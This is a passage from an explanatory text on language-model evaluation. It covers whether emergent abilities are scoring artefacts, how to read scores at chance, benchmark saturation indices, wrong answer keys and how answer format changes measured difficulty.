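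In multiple-choice tasks, evaluators can also divide the probability the model gives the correct option by the total it gives all the options. This share measures how strongly the model prefers the correct option to the wrong ones. The Brier score takes the share for each option and adds up the squared differences from the ideal values, which are 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others.

A model can improve on a continuous measure without getting better at the task. A model that assigns all its probability to one of four options at random has an average Brier score of 1.5. If it learns to give each option equal probability, its score improves to 0.75 because it is less overconfident, but it still can't identify the right option.

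### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers disagree about whether the scoring or real changes in the models cause scores to rise suddenly from near chance. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models. In few-shot tests, an emergent ability appears as scores near chance up to a certain model size and well above chance beyond it. Their examples included WiC and MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. On MMLU, models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 billion or more did much better.

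Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. They tested GPT-3 models of different sizes on two-shot arithmetic problems. Accuracy on four- and five-digit answers rose suddenly with model size. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance, which counts how many tokens one would have to change, add or remove to reach the correct answer, the improvement was gradual. They also generated more test problems and found that even the small models scored slightly above chance, which the original tests had been too small to show.

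Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo then looked at the abilities that an earlier list had labelled emergent on BIG-bench. More than 92% appeared under exact match or ordinary multiple-choice accuracy, though this figure is weaker evidence if most BIG-bench tasks use those two scoring rules anyway. As a more direct test, they took tasks on which Google's LaMDA models showed a jump in multiple-choice accuracy and rescored the same models with the Brier score. The jump disappeared. They concluded only that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be artefacts, not that language models can't have any.

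Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this argument. On six emergent BIG-bench tasks, they found that the probability of the correct answer was already improving in models that still scored near the floor. But they thought the lack of partial credit didn't fully explain the jumps in scores, because jumps also occur in classification tasks, which don't require the model to get a long answer entirely right.

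Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave a stronger reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of text and compared them by pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts that text. On MMLU, a similar Chinese exam set, and English and Chinese versions of a set of maths word problems, models scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The threshold was about the same for models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, but the figure of 2.2 does not apply to models trained on other text or with other tokens. On the two exam sets, improvement still began at a threshold when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the correct option instead of accuracy. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but they argue that this need not reflect progress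 on the task, for the reason in the four-option example above.

Du and colleagues also tested the models on RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions about a passage, in much the same format as MMLU. Accuracy on RACE rose from the beginning. If scoring by accuracy were enough to produce a long flat stretch, RACE should have had one too. Du and colleagues suggest that MMLU is flat for longer because it is harder.

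*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar pattern in small models that learned to recall sequences from earlier in their input. Larger models acquired each ability after fewer training examples, but models of nearly all sizes acquired it at about the same loss.

### Why wrong options matter

The two sides partly measure different things. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the steps from the probability of the correct answer to accuracy, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each item, it calculates how closely the model's score correlates with training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of items when the score was the logarithm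 of the correct answer's probability. When that probability was divided by the total probability of all the options, only about 40% of items had a correlation that high. Switching to the Brier score made little further difference, but switching to accuracy weakened the correlation again.

Predicting how far the probability of the correct answer will rise is not enough to predict multiple-choice accuracy, because accuracy also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4. If the other three have 0.2 each, the model gets the item right. If one of them has 0.6, it gets the item wrong.

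Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues also found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tended to rise together as computation increased. This suggests that models learn what a plausible answer looks like before they learn which plausible answer is true. If so, answer probability can improve steadily even when models start choosing correctly only late, and the main findings of both sides can be true. An evaluator who sees answer probability improve while accuracy is at chance should therefore check whether the probabilities of the wrong options have risen just as much. If they have, the model may only have learned the style of the answers. This check is easy in multiple-choice tasks, but free-text tasks have no fixed set of wrong answers to compare with. The practical gains from bits-per-byte are largest for small models, which a later section covers.

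### Scores that fall before they rise

Scores can also fall from chance to below chance. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested the eleven winning tasks on PaLM, which was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the original tests. Scores still declined steadily on only four tasks. On six, they fell as models grew and then rose again, a pattern known as U-shaped scaling.

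Their tentative explanation is that each task contains an easier "distractor" task with different answers. Small models can do neither task and score at chance. Medium-sized models can do only the distractor, so they score below chance. Large models learn to ignore the distractor. For example, a model that overlooks the word "not" in a negated question will choose the wrong answer. On several of the six tasks, however, the largest model recovered from the dip but still did no better than the smallest.

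With one solved example in the prompt, none of the four declining tasks still showed a steady decline. Three became U-shaped and one became flat. An example whose answer contradicts the distractor presumably lets the model identify the intended task. The same model can therefore score below chance with no examples and above chance with one.

Distractors can also keep a total score at chance even as models' answers change a great deal. For example, a test might have 50 ordinary two-option questions and 50 negated ones. A small model guesses and gets about 50% on both halves. A medium-sized model that overlooks "not" gets 90% of the ordinary questions and 10% of the negated ones, so its total is also 50%. A larger model that understands negation gets 90% on both. The totals are 50%, 50% and 90%, which looks like a plateau followed by a jump.

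Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, argue that a flat overall score on a real benchmark can hide opposite trends on easy and hard questions. They tested 56 models and sorted the MMLU questions into ten groups by difficulty. As training computation increased, performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easiest rose, fell and then rose again. The opposite trends roughly cancelled out until the final rise on the easy questions, which began at about the point where overall accuracy started to rise sharply. Wu and Lo found versions of the same pattern on five BIG-bench tasks.

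In one of the hardest MMLU questions, the model must complete "The second law of thermodynamics tells us that heat doesn't flow from". The smaller models gave an average probability of 0.18 to the correct option, "cold to hot without external energy", and 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be a reasonable choice if the sentence said "does" instead of "doesn't".

Part of the pattern may come from how Wu and Lo grouped the questions. They defined difficulty by the results of the models below the jump, then plotted the same models' results for each group. As models become more confident without becoming more accurate, they do better on questions where their favourite option is right and worse on the rest. Sorting by those results would make scores on the "easy" and "hard" groups diverge even if the models had learned nothing. Their example of a very easy question asks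 what share of Americans favoured the Social Security Act in 1935. The options are 90%, 70%, 50% and 30%, in that order, and the smaller models gave them average probabilities of 0.44, 0.30, 0.17 and 0.09. A preference for early options or large numbers would produce the same figures as knowledge of American history. Grouping questions by a property of their text, such as whether they contain a negation, would avoid this problem.

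Wu and Lo also used the two trends to predict the jump. They fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions, using only models below the threshold, and averaged the curves. On MMLU this predicted the rise, while a standard S-shaped curve fitted to total accuracy did not. However, they had located the threshold by eye and chosen the type of curve after seeing the U-shapes, so we don't yet know how well the method would predict a jump that hasn't happened. They also caution that some emergent tasks may not show these opposite trends.

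### Jumps within a single training run

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied small Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters, during training. Each size had ten training runs with different random starting values. One test was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. At the smaller sizes, some runs learned to do this and others never did. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten runs learned it, but at different times.

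The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two consecutive checkpoints. Exact-match scoring can't explain this jump, because the answer was one token long and the measure was continuous. Baherwani and colleagues also traced the jump to a change in the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. When they copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it, the earlier model recovered most of the improvement.

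This is good evidence that some jumps are real, though it comes from small models and very simple tasks, mostly tested on one item at a time. The plots also show the probability itself, so a gradual rise from one in a million to one in a thousand would look flat.

Chance in training also affects comparisons between model sizes. Baherwani and colleagues build on *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), which found that models of the same size often either solve a task reliably or fail completely, depending on their random starting values. Larger models are more likely to succeed. With one training run per size, as is usual for expensive models, a steady increase in the probability of success can look like a threshold at a particular size. A score at or near chance may then reflect an unlucky run more than the model's size or design.

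Larger models may also be better at using the prompt, which could make several abilities seem to appear together. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes the argument that so-called emergent abilities come from predictably improving in-context learning, combined with training to follow instructions. If so, a few-shot score that rises above chance may show that the model has become able to infer the task from the examples, and it may already have had the knowledge the task requires.

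### What can be concluded from a score at chance

A score at chance puts an upper bound on how well the model can do the task in the form tested. Suppose a model gets 26 of 100 four-option items right. The 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from 18% to 35%. If the model either knows an answer or guesses, 35% accuracy corresponds to knowing about 14% of the answers, so the result is compatible with knowing anywhere from none of them to about one in seven. With 260 right out of 1,000, the upper limit on the share known falls to about 5%.

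This limit applies only to the prompt, answer format and scoring rule that the evaluator used. It doesn't show that the model lacks the ability, since a single example in the prompt can raise a model's score above chance. A lack of ability becomes more plausible if the score stays at chance across several prompts and formats, if no group of items is well above or below chance, and if the model gives the correct options no more probability than the wrong ones. Claims that an ability is absent deserve the same scrutiny as claims that one has emerged, for which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether the result survives changes of metric, prompt and item subset, and whether there is a mechanism to explain it.

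Two scores at chance also do not show that the models are equal. If one model gets 25 of 100 items right and another gets 27, and the evaluator treats the scores as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +14 points. More items would narrow the interval, but the evaluator would learn little about relative ability even from a precise estimate. Very hard items compress real differences, as in the earlier example of two models half a logit apart. The models may also be failing for different reasons, like the guesser and the model that overlooks "not".

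To compare such models, an evaluator needs easier items that test the same ability, or other tasks that can substitute for the hard one. *Predictable Emergent Abilities of LLMs* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to find substitutes. The method selects tasks whose scores vary across existing models in the same way as scores on the target task, keeps those that give stable results in small models, and combines them into a prediction. In a case study on using software tools, the predictions correlated strongly with later performance. The method requires some existing models to score above the floor on the target task, since otherwise there is no variation to match. It also assumes that the tasks will be related in the same way in the new model.

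## Scores at the ceiling

Near a task's ceiling, models' scores bunch together. Late in 2025, the five best results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition maths problems, ranged from 98.2% to 99.2%, a difference of about five problems. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. The models may all have mastered the task, or they may differ in ways that 500 problems are too few to show. Some of their remaining "errors" may also be mistakes in the answer key.

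### Saturation and stagnation

Saturation differs from stagnation in that scores are near the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues leave human performance out of both definitions, because models can all outscore people and still differ from one another. In slides on the study, they give an example of stagnation from the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles on coloured grids, where a new kind of model ended the stagnation.

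Their saturation index compares the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅ with the random error expected on a test of n items:

SE = √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Akhtar and colleagues call values from 0.7 to 0.9 high and values of 0.9 or more very high.

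The formula has √n where an ordinary standard error has n, so a test of 10,000 items is treated as if it had only 100. Akhtar and colleagues chose this because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise look unsaturated almost regardless of the scores. The choice is partly reasonable, because leaderboard scores also vary with prompts and testing set-ups, and adding items doesn't reduce that variation. But the study doesn't measure this variation, so the square root is a compromise rather than an estimate of its effect.

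### Testing the index with numbers

The table applies the formula to two invented cases and three real ones, first with √n and then with the full number of items.

| Case | Best and fifth scores (%) | Items | Index with √n | Index with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, near the top | 92 and 90 | 10,000 | 0.78 | Almost 0 |
| Invented, near the bottom | 3 and 2 | 2,500 | 0.90 | 0.006 |
| MATH-500 | 99.2 and 98.2 | 500 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
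| LiveBench | About 79 and 78 | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 2.9 and 0 | 68 | 0.78 | 0.13 |

In the first case the gap is 4.9 ordinary standard errors, so the two models almost certainly differ on this task, but the task still counts as highly saturated under the index.

The second case shows that the index doesn't distinguish the floor from the ceiling. Scores of 3% and 2% give the same value as scores of 98% and 97%, because s(1 − s) is symmetric about s = 0.5. The formula has no separate estimate of the ceiling; Akhtar and colleagues use the highest observed score instead, so the best model is at the ceiling by definition.

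This happens with real benchmarks too. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test in which five models had one attempt at each of 68 mathematical conjectures. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two and the other four resolved none. The index is 0.78, the same as for the models that scored 92% and 90%, even though 66 of the conjectures were left unresolved. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that a high index can occur at low scores, and they describe LiveBench, a regularly updated suite on which the best models score about 79%, as probably stagnated.

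Scores can keep rising even when the index is high. For GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Akhtar and colleagues list top scores from 82.9% to 87.7%, which give an index of about 0.80. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) later recorded 91.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In September 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its overall index of model ability because it considered the set saturated.

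The index's labels are also looser than a significance test. Akhtar and colleagues count two scores as statistically alike if R is below 1.96, which corresponds to any index above about 0.02. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many subjects, R is 1.23 and the index is 0.22. They conclude that the benchmark still separates the best models well, even though R is below their cutoff. The conclusion is right, since the 11.4-point gap is 8.7 ordinary standard errors, but it doesn't follow from the R they calculated.

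Akhtar and colleagues tested how much their choices matter. When they used the test size n instead of √n, the order of the 60 benchmarks in their study changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks kept the same label. That share was 23.3% when they ignored test size and 48.3% when they used the third-best score instead of the fifth-best. They emphasise that the order is stable and that most changes were to a neighbouring label. The index is therefore reasonable for comparing how saturated benchmarks are, but it gives much weaker support for any count of saturated benchmarks. Using n instead of √n could only make that count smaller.

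### Which benchmarks saturate

The default formula gives 29 of the 60 benchmarks a score of 0.7 or more, and 14 of those a score of 0.9 or more. Akhtar and colleagues took the benchmarks mainly from model developers' reports published between January 2022 and November 2025. They recorded 14 properties of each benchmark and looked for those associated with saturation.

Age and test-set size were the most consistent predictors in a regression that included the properties together. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60. This age trend is not statistically significant on its own. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually tune their models to any fixed test, but acknowledge that their data can't establish the cause.

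The index partly builds in the effect of test-set size, because its formula includes n, the number of items. If a benchmark with an index of 0.90 grows from 500 items to 10,000 and the scores don't change, the index falls to 0.62. A larger test does separate models better, as the standard error formula implies, but the regression adds little independent evidence for that.

Several popular precautions made no reliable difference. Benchmarks were about as saturated whether their test sets were private or public, whether their answers were open-ended or chosen from fixed options, and whether or not they were built from templates. The result for private test sets is weak because the study included only four benchmarks that had them. If secrecy halved the rate of saturation, we would expect about one of the four to be saturated instead of two, and no statistical test could detect that difference.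 The evidence on answer types is stronger because the study compared 31 open-ended benchmarks with 28 closed ones of similar age.

Expert-written benchmarks seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones, even at similar ages, but the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, so the study can't cleanly separate the effect of expert writing from that of age. Age also seems to explain most of the apparent advantage of multilingual benchmarks, which were on average 16 months younger than the English-only ones.

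### How wrong answer keys lower the ceiling

An evaluator needs to know where the ceiling is to tell saturation from stagnation. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applied the index to different types of task and found that the maths benchmarks with a high index all had near-perfect top scores, but most writing benchmarks, and some question-answering sets with ambiguous questions, levelled off far lower. Majumdar attributes the lower scores to the prompts, which leave out something the right output depends on, such as a reader's taste. If so, better models will not raise those scores. But a weakness shared by all current models would produce the same pattern.

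A faulty answer key also lowers the ceiling. If a share e of the keyed answers is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 1 − e. Wrong keys also add noise. If two models would score 99% and 97% on a four-option task with a perfect key, the gap is two standard errors wide with about 390 items. If 6.5% of the keyed answers are wrong, the scores fall to about 92.6% and 90.8%, and reaching the same threshold takes about 1,800 items. Comparing the models item by item recovers most of this loss, because both models are usually marked wrong on the items with wrong keys.

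An error rate of 6.5% is realistic. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. Fourteen experts rechecked 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects and found errors in more than 9% of this sample, called MMLU-Redux. Some questions had the wrong answer in the key, some had no right option or several, and others were too unclear to answer. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions were flawed, and about a third had a wrong key. Many of the virology errors probably arose when the questions were copied from their source. In formal logic, one key accepts (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C but rejects F ∧ L ∧ ¬C, which means the same thing.

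Gema and colleagues also report that removing flawed questions changed the ranking of models. In virology, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to joint first. Neither ranking is strong evidence of which model knows more virology, because the scores were close together both times. The ten models in the comparison originally scored between 55% and 60%. Only 43 virology questions survived the check, and every model got between 37 and 40 of them right. The rise in scores, to between 86% and 93%, shows more clearly that models that had seemed mediocre at virology were in fact good at it.

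In law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on the flawed questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues see this as possible evidence that the models had memorised the answer key. That is plausible for questions whose marked answer is plainly wrong, but a model can sometimes work out the intended answer to a badly worded question it has not seen before.

### What remains after cleaning

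Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, investigated whether the last few errors on old benchmarks were real model errors. They sampled questions from fifteen benchmarks and inspected each one that any of several leading models had got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. They called the resulting sets "platinum" benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be possible. The table shows three of them, with error counts averaged over the models tested.

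| Set | What the model does | Flawed questions | Errors per model before cleaning | Errors per model after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | Simple arithmetic word problems | 30 of 300 | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | Longer school maths problems | 27 of 300 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| Winograd WSC | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 5 of 200 | 16.6 | 15.0 |

Flawed questions explain about three-quarters of the errors on SVAMP, half of those on GSM8K and a tenth of those on Winograd WSC. The last errors are therefore mostly noise on SVAMP, but not on Winograd WSC.

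The 24 models tested, all current in January 2025, each made between one and 19 genuine errors on the 274 cleaned GSM8K problems. Some of the errors were systematic. Asked how many six-seat buses 4,422 students need, one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated 737 but then rounded it up to 738. It made this mistake 20% of the time on similar problems whose answer was a prime number.

The GSM8K figures also show that models can score above 1 − e. With 9% of the questions flawed, the estimated ceiling was 91%, but the average model scored 96.6% on the original sample. The models must have matched the key on many of the flawed questions, either because the intended answer was obvious or because they had seen it in training. A score above the estimated ceiling is therefore a reason to check for memorisation.

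Harder benchmarks have the same problem, which can make a nearly saturated test look difficult. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review questions that models had apparently failed on six physics benchmarks. Most of the apparent failures came from faults in the question, the answer key or the automatic grader. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent expression √6P/18.

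After the review, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. But the revised score covers only 116 of the original 202 questions. The model had about 96 right answers before and 91 after, so the rise came from dropping questions. The result for CMT-Benchmark, a set of condensed matter theory questions, is more convincing because the reviewers kept 49 of its 50 questions, after repairing 29 of them. The same model's score there rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

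Both cleaning projects mainly checked questions that models had failed. They would have missed most questions on which a model got credit for matching a wrong answer key, so the cleaned scores are probably a little too high. Checking a random sample of questions, as Gema and colleagues did, avoids this bias but takes much more work to find the same number of errors.

Expert authorship doesn't prevent such faults. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the research group Epoch AI's June 2026 update to its collection of research-level maths problems addressed errors in 42% of them. Errors are especially common among questions that every model fails, so a benchmark made only of such questions will tend to have a less accurate answer key than the set it came from. In *MMGist* (2026), a study of questions about images, 27.8% of the questions that all twelve models missed were defective.

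### SNIPS, a saturated classification task

SNIPS tests whether a model can sort requests to a voice assistant into seven intents, such as adding a song to a playlist. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested 41 fairly small open models on it, with no solved examples in the prompt. The best model scored 99.8%, and 32 scored above 80%. One of these, the older base model BLOOM-7B, scored 91.4% on SNIPS but only 25.0% on MASSIVE, a similar set with 60 intents. A high score on SNIPS is therefore poor evidence that a model can classify requests in general.

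Ganesh and colleagues call a benchmark saturated if more than half of the models score above 80%. By this rule, SNIPS is saturated but MASSIVE is not. They describe MASSIVE as highly discriminating because scores on it ranged from 0% to 71.8%.

The rule used by Akhtar and colleagues gives a different result because it considers only the best models. The top five on MASSIVE scored between 68.6% and 71.8% on 500 items, and Ganesh and colleagues found no significant difference between any two of them. The index for MASSIVE is 0.95. MASSIVE separates weak models from strong ones but no longer separates the strongest from one another. SNIPS can still separate some models that score above 80%, since the gap between BLOOM-7B and the best model is more than six standard errors. Whether a task is saturated therefore depends on which models the evaluator wants to compare.

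Some of MASSIVE's difficulty may also come from its labels. The most common mistake for 21 of the 41 models was to label a request to play music as a question about music. When models from many developers make the same mistake, overlapping labels are a likely cause. If the labels do overlap, the ceiling is below 100%.

### Mastery or lost resolution

Saturation on a valid benchmark is good news, because it means the models can do the task. A company that wants a model to sort customer requests wants several candidates to score close to 100% and doesn't need the test to separate them. But a high score on a small, narrow or faulty test can be mistaken for mastery. In their slides, Akhtar and colleagues call saturation on a benchmark with known validity problems the worst case, because it creates false confidence that a question about ability is settled.

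It is useful to check the remaining errors by hand, as Vendrow and colleagues did. If nearly all of them come from mistakes in the answer key, the models have reached the ceiling. If many are the models' own mistakes, there are still differences to measure, and adding items may reveal them. On MATH-500, it would take about 1,000 problems, twice as many as the set contains, for a true gap between 99.2% and 98.2% to equal two standard errors.

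Test size also limits how strong a claim of mastery can be. A model that gets all 500 items right could still have a true error rate of up to about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. To show that it makes fewer than one error in a thousand, it would have to answer about 3,000 items without a mistake.

Repeating and varying the questions shows whether a model succeeds consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 groups of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as counting mugs in a picture. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would get 16 correct answers in a row, four for each question in a group. The average for the five models was 85.8%.

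If a model with 97% accuracy failed at random, it would succeed 16 times in a row only 61% of the time. The observed figure is higher, which means that failures cluster on particular questions. These models have mastered most of the groups but have persistent weaknesses in a few, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show. The test is harder than its subject matter suggests, though. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one recent model had failed, and people who tried the original question in each group got 90.8% right.

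Another approach is to compare the quality of answers that have the same mark. *SEAL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) took eight models with close scores on each of four benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and had a language model judge their existing answers against each other in a knockout tournament. The resulting rankings had correlations of 0.83 to 1.00 with those from judging every possible pair. The tournament is therefore a good shortcut, but the same kind of judge produced both rankings, so their agreement doesn't show that either is right. On GSM8K, the ranking from judging every pair correlated at −0.57 with the ranking by accuracy. With models this close, the accuracy ranking may have been mostly noise. The judge may also have rewarded something other than correct answers, such as clearer explanations, in which case the old questions are now measuring a different ability.

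## How the answer format changes a task's difficulty

A model can score at chance on the same questions in one format and well above chance in another. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a standard for testing base models, uses a school science question as an example: "What is Earth's core mostly made of?" The options are basalt, iron (the right answer), magma and quartz.

### One question in four formats

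| Format | What the model sees | What the evaluator scores | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloze formulation | The question | The probability of each full answer text ("basalt", "iron" and so on) as a continuation | 25% |
| Multiple-choice formulation | The question and the options, labelled A to D | The probability of each letter | 25% |
| Hybrid formulation | The question and the options, without letters | The probability of each full answer text | 25% |
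| Free generation | The question | The answer that the model writes | Close to 0 |

In the cloze formulation, the prompt doesn't list the answer options, so the model can't compare them, and an option such as "none of the above" makes no sense on its own. The scoring also favours short or common answers.

The multiple-choice formulation lets the model compare the options. Each answer is a single letter, so its length no longer matters. But the model has to match the correct answer to its letter, and it may be biased toward certain letters or positions regardless of the question. The hybrid formulation removes the letters but brings back the problem of long and unusual answers.

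In free generation, the main problem is grading. Exact match would reject "an iron-nickel alloy" even when it is more precise than the answer key. Some questions also depend on their options. "Which of these is a metal?" has dozens of right answers if the prompt omits the options.

### Correcting for length and prior probability

Cloze and hybrid scoring start from the logarithm of each answer's probability, which tends to be lower for long answers. Gu and colleagues compare the raw score with three corrections, where a is the answer and q the question:

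- per token: ln P(a | q) / number of tokens in a
- per character: ln P(a | q) / number of characters in a
- pointwise mutual information (PMI): ln P(a | q) − ln P(a | "Answer:")

PMI measures how much the question raises an answer's probability, compared with a prompt that contains only the word "Answer:". Suppose a model gives "bathtub" a probability of 2% and "whirlpool bath" 0.2%. "Bathtub" has the higher raw score, but "whirlpool bath" has the higher log probability per character (−0.44, compared with −0.56). If the probabilities without the question are 1 in 10,000 for "bathtub" and 1 in a million for "whirlpool bath", the question makes them 200 and 2,000 times as likely, so "whirlpool bath" also has the higher PMI.

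Averaging over tokens creates its own bias. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, give the example of the label "Business & Finance". After "Business &", the word "Finance" is almost certain, which raises the label's average even if the text is about something else.

Gu and colleagues fixed one correction for each of ten tasks. They used PMI where the answers contain unusual phrases, division by character count for most other tasks, and no correction for BoolQ, where the answers are "yes" and "no". Dividing by character count slightly helped some models on BoolQ, but only because "yes" is one letter longer. Averaged over 15 models, these choices scored at most 1.1 points below the best correction for each model. By comparison, the choice between cloze and lettered options can change a score by more than 20 points.

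### Why small models fail with lettered options

The 15 base models had between 1 and 70 billion parameters. On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest scored close to chance in the multiple-choice formulation but above chance in cloze, so they evidently had some of the knowledge but couldn't yet express it by choosing a letter. Cloze understates the ability of strong models. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% in multiple choice and 69.0% in cloze.

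The same change happens within a single training run. On MMLU, OLMo-7B-0424 scored at chance in the multiple-choice formulation until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens. Its cloze score was informative early but later levelled off, and the multiple-choice score overtook it. Some of the sudden rises described earlier may therefore come from models learning to answer with option letters, although that wouldn't explain why Du and colleagues found no plateau on RACE, which has much the same format as MMLU.

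The answer format can also change how models compare. On one leaderboard, which used the cloze format for ARC-Challenge, Llama 2 13B scored 59.4% and Llama 3 8B scored 60.2%, which suggests that they are about equally good. Meta reported 67.6% and 78.6% using the multiple-choice format. Both sources used 25 shots, so a reader given only the task name and number of shots could not have told the two tests apart.

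Gu and colleagues recommend testing every model in both formulations and reporting the higher score. Having two attempts raises the expected score of a model that guesses at random, but only by about 0.7 points on ARC-Challenge's 1,172 items. More seriously, the reported scores then mix results from two different tests. If a model's higher-scoring format changes during training, its later gains partly reflect a growing ability to answer with option letters.

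### Testing the choice of format on 26 small models

In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) asked which way of testing gives developers the most useful signal during training. They tested 26 models, each with 2 billion parameters, on 80 tasks. The models had the same design and differed only in their training text, which was 100 billion tokens of Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish.

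Qian and colleagues varied eight choices: the formulation, the correction for length or prior probability, the metric, the number of shots, the number of prompts, the rescaling of scores, the averaging over tasks and, for written answers, the method of generating text. They favoured setups whose scores rose steadily during training, ended well above chance and ranked the models consistently. An option's win rate is the share of comparisons it won with the other choices held fixed, averaged over these three criteria. They then repeated the analysis on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

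| Choice | Option | Win rate, 2B models (%) | Win rate, larger models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Cloze | 76 | 61 |
| Formulation | Multiple-choice | 20 | 38 |
| Metric | Answer probability | 93 | 63 |
| Metric | Accuracy | 6 | 37 |
| Prompts | A single prompt | 37 | 35 |
| Rescaling | Z-score | 39 | 49 |

Cloze and answer probability stayed ahead, but by less. On ranking consistency alone, the multiple-choice formulation rose from 33% to 71%. The three larger models were also trained on 60 to 150 times as much text as the small ones, so the change can't be attributed to size alone.

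Five-shot prompts worked better than zero-shot prompts in 70% of comparisons at 2 billion parameters, and they remained better for the larger models. Using several prompts was better than using one, but it made little difference whether the evaluator averaged the scores or took the maximum. The maximum was further above chance, partly because the best of several scores is above the average even if the model is guessing, which is the reason for Yauney and Mimno's baseline.

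No rescaling method was consistently best. When the metric was accuracy, leaving scores unchanged or adjusting them for chance worked clearly better than the two methods that also equalise the spread of scores across tasks. When the metric was answer probability, the choice of rescaling method made little difference.

A developer who picked the wrong evaluation setup could have chosen the wrong training data. Qian and colleagues ranked six Norwegian models, each trained on a different corpus, with two setups. One used cloze and accuracy, and the other used the multiple-choice formulation and answer probability. The setups also differed in rescaling, averaging and length correction. The rank correlation was −0.6, so the setups ranked 12 of the 15 pairs of corpora in opposite orders. The corpus MADLAD-400 came first under one setup and last under the other, while two machine-translated corpora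 moved from the bottom to the top.

The setups differed in five ways, so the reversal doesn't show the effect of the formulation alone. It also doesn't show which ranking was right. Both setups combined a choice the study recommends for small models with one it advises against. In the second setup, answer probability is the probability of the right letter, which for models this small may mostly measure whether they have learned to answer with a letter at all.

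Qian and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for the best setup, and that a setup could do well on all three criteria while measuring something narrow. Answer probability is open to this objection because it can rise along with the probabilities of the wrong options. The comparison of formulations covers only Finnish and Norwegian. The hybrid formulation was tested only in Norwegian, where it was the best choice for the larger models. Qian and colleagues call the differences between scales suggestive because, with only three larger models, they had few rankings to compare.

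### Label bias in classification

In classification, a model can score badly because it favours one label. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 four labelled film reviews and asked it to classify others as positive or negative. Changing only the order of the examples could move its accuracy from 54% to 93%.

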